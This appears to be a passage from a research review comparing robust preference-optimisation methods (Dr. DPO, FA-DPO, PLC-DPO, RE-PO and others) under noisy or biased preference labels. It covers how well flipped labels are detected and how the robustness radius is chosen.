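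In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote reward functions for a public health programme, and an AI judge compared the policies those functions produced. Raising label corruption from α = 0 to α = 0.3 lowered DPO's win rate from 55.0% to 45.0% but raised DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. Corruption shouldn't nearly double a method's win rate, so something other than label quality probably had a large effect on these scores.

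*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with high losses. Its accuracy was 66.2% with clean labels and 58.8% with 40% noise, compared with 63.5% and 55.3% for cDPO. Most of its 3.5-point lead under noise was already present with clean labels, where it led by 2.7 points. Comparisons of robust methods that report only the noisy scores can easily miss this.

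Several papers from 2026 add new methods to the comparison:

- GAPO, from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), beats earlier robust losses under random flips and under flips that favour short answers, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% random flips, its length-adjusted win rate is only slightly above Dr. DPO's 27.4%.
- *PORT* (2026) reweights individual tokens instead of whole responses. Its lead over the best whole-response method grows from 0.03 at 20% flips to 0.06 at 40%.
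- *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) compares two versions of a method called ShaPO at flip rates up to 40%. The version that consults a separate reward model does best at every rate.

ShaPO's reward model explains its result, because the model never saw the flipped labels and so supplies information that no loss function can recover from them. This extra information also makes the comparison with ordinary DPO uneven.

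Each of these comparisons included a method designed by the researchers who ran it. The closest to independent evidence are the tests of older methods by Wu and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, but both groups tuned or implemented the competing methods themselves. Wu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so these experiments provide little evidence about the behavior of robust losses in much larger models.

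### Random disagreement and systematic error

The type of label noise can matter more than its rate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels favored the response with the lower reward, but the expected relation between reward and model size still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, so these errors reflect ordinary disagreement rather than corruption, and they average out as the data grow. Reversing a third of the labels according to length is much more harmful.

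*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that systematically shifting the ratings used to train 8-billion-parameter reward models barely changed their scores on two benchmarks, while random label noise steadily reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell less on safety comparisons than on difficult chat and reasoning. The result for shifted ratings may not extend to length bias, which can reverse the order of two answers.

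### Finding the wrong labels

A developer who could identify the corrupted labels could remove or reverse them, and would not need a worst-case loss. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, FA-DPO's estimated flip probabilities correlate at 0.935 with the true ones. This depends on a warm-up in which the flip model learns before the two models train in turns. With 20% flips on HH Golden, accuracy is between 97% and 99% with the warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it.

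*PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the researchers planted flipped labels specifically on hard pairs. The method estimates the probability that each label is correct, flipped or a tie. The researchers measured detection as the chance that a planted flip receives a higher flip probability than a label they didn't flip, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Planted flips | Average estimated flip probability | Detection score |
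|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.265 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.336 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.417 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.470 | 0.592 |

At the lower rates, the method assigns the planted flips lower suspicion scores than the untouched labels. It also estimates far more flips than the researchers planted, although some of the excess may be genuine errors in the original data. These figures come from one aggressive setting on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers present the score as a diagnostic, not as a measure of label correction. Still, the results differ greatly from those of FA-DPO. A flip between two similar answers leaves little evidence, so it is harder to detect than a length-dependent flip, which can be identified from the answers' lengths.

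*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the probability that each label is correct. It alternates between estimating these probabilities and retraining the model with the labels weighted accordingly. According to the paper's theorem, this recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and every step uses all the data. On Mistral and Llama 3 models, the method raised win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0%. AlpacaEval 2 scores the models' answers, so these gains do not establish that the reliability estimates were right.

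*CompassDPO* (2026), first released as wDPO, relies even more on the model's own scores. It uses the implicit margin during training to determine how to treat unreliable comparisons, without a separate reward model. The PLC-DPO results are a reason for caution, since the model's own scores may not separate wrong labels from right ones on hard pairs.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares a new method for training reward models with 14 existing ways of handling label noise. But the researchers train only a small network on features from a finished reward model. Those features reflect earlier preference training, so the task is easier than learning preferences from corrupted labels alone.

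### Choosing the radius

The theorems hold for any permitted radius ρ but provide no rule for choosing one. Li and colleagues tried radii up to the true size of the bias and selected the one with the lowest validation loss under strong adversarial stress. At all three bias limits, they selected the largest radius they tried. This outcome was likely under their criterion because an untrained policy has almost the lowest possible worst-case loss in their test.

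Li and colleagues also give a rule that protects usefulness by taking the largest radius ρ that lowers expected clean reward by no more than 0.001. At a bias limit of 0.075, this gives a ρ of about 0.002, one fortieth of the other choice. A developer cannot apply the rule directly because it requires the true reward. They describe the choice of radius as a matter of risk tolerance that the robust objective does not settle.

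For real use, they suggest choosing the radius ρ by validating under simulated errors, judging how much risk is acceptable, or calibrating from annotator disagreement. Calibrating from disagreement could easily make the radius too large, because much disagreement does not come from mistakes. Setting ρ to MultiPref's disagreement rate of 39%, if the theorem allowed it at all, would leave a margin of zero on any comparison with an observed share between 11% and 89%.

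Small radii generally worked best in the language-model experiments. In Wu and colleagues' sweep with 40% of rankings corrupted by near-ties, τ peaks at 0.274 with a radius of ρ = 0.05, then drops to 0.247 at 0.20 and 0.103 at 0.50. The best radius therefore has no obvious relation to the share of corrupted rankings. Kim and colleagues found that DPO-PRO did best with a small radius on clean labels and a larger one when most preferences were reversed, but a developer would have to know which case applied to choose between them.

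An alternative is to test several radii on held-out labels, which can work even if those labels are noisy. If flips occur at random and at the same rate ε everywhere, they shrink the accuracy difference between two models by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its sign. Suppose two models disagree on a tenth of the test pairs and one is 2 points more accurate. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 1,000 test pairs with clean labels, or about 2,800 if a fifth of the labels have flipped.

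If the held-out labels had the same length bias as the training labels, the model that had learned the bias best would score highest. A developer who suspects systematic error therefore needs some comparisons from more careful annotators. A thousand of these would be a small addition to UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 training pairs, and the developer could use them to test rDPO, FA-DPO or ordinary DPO, as well as each value of ρ.
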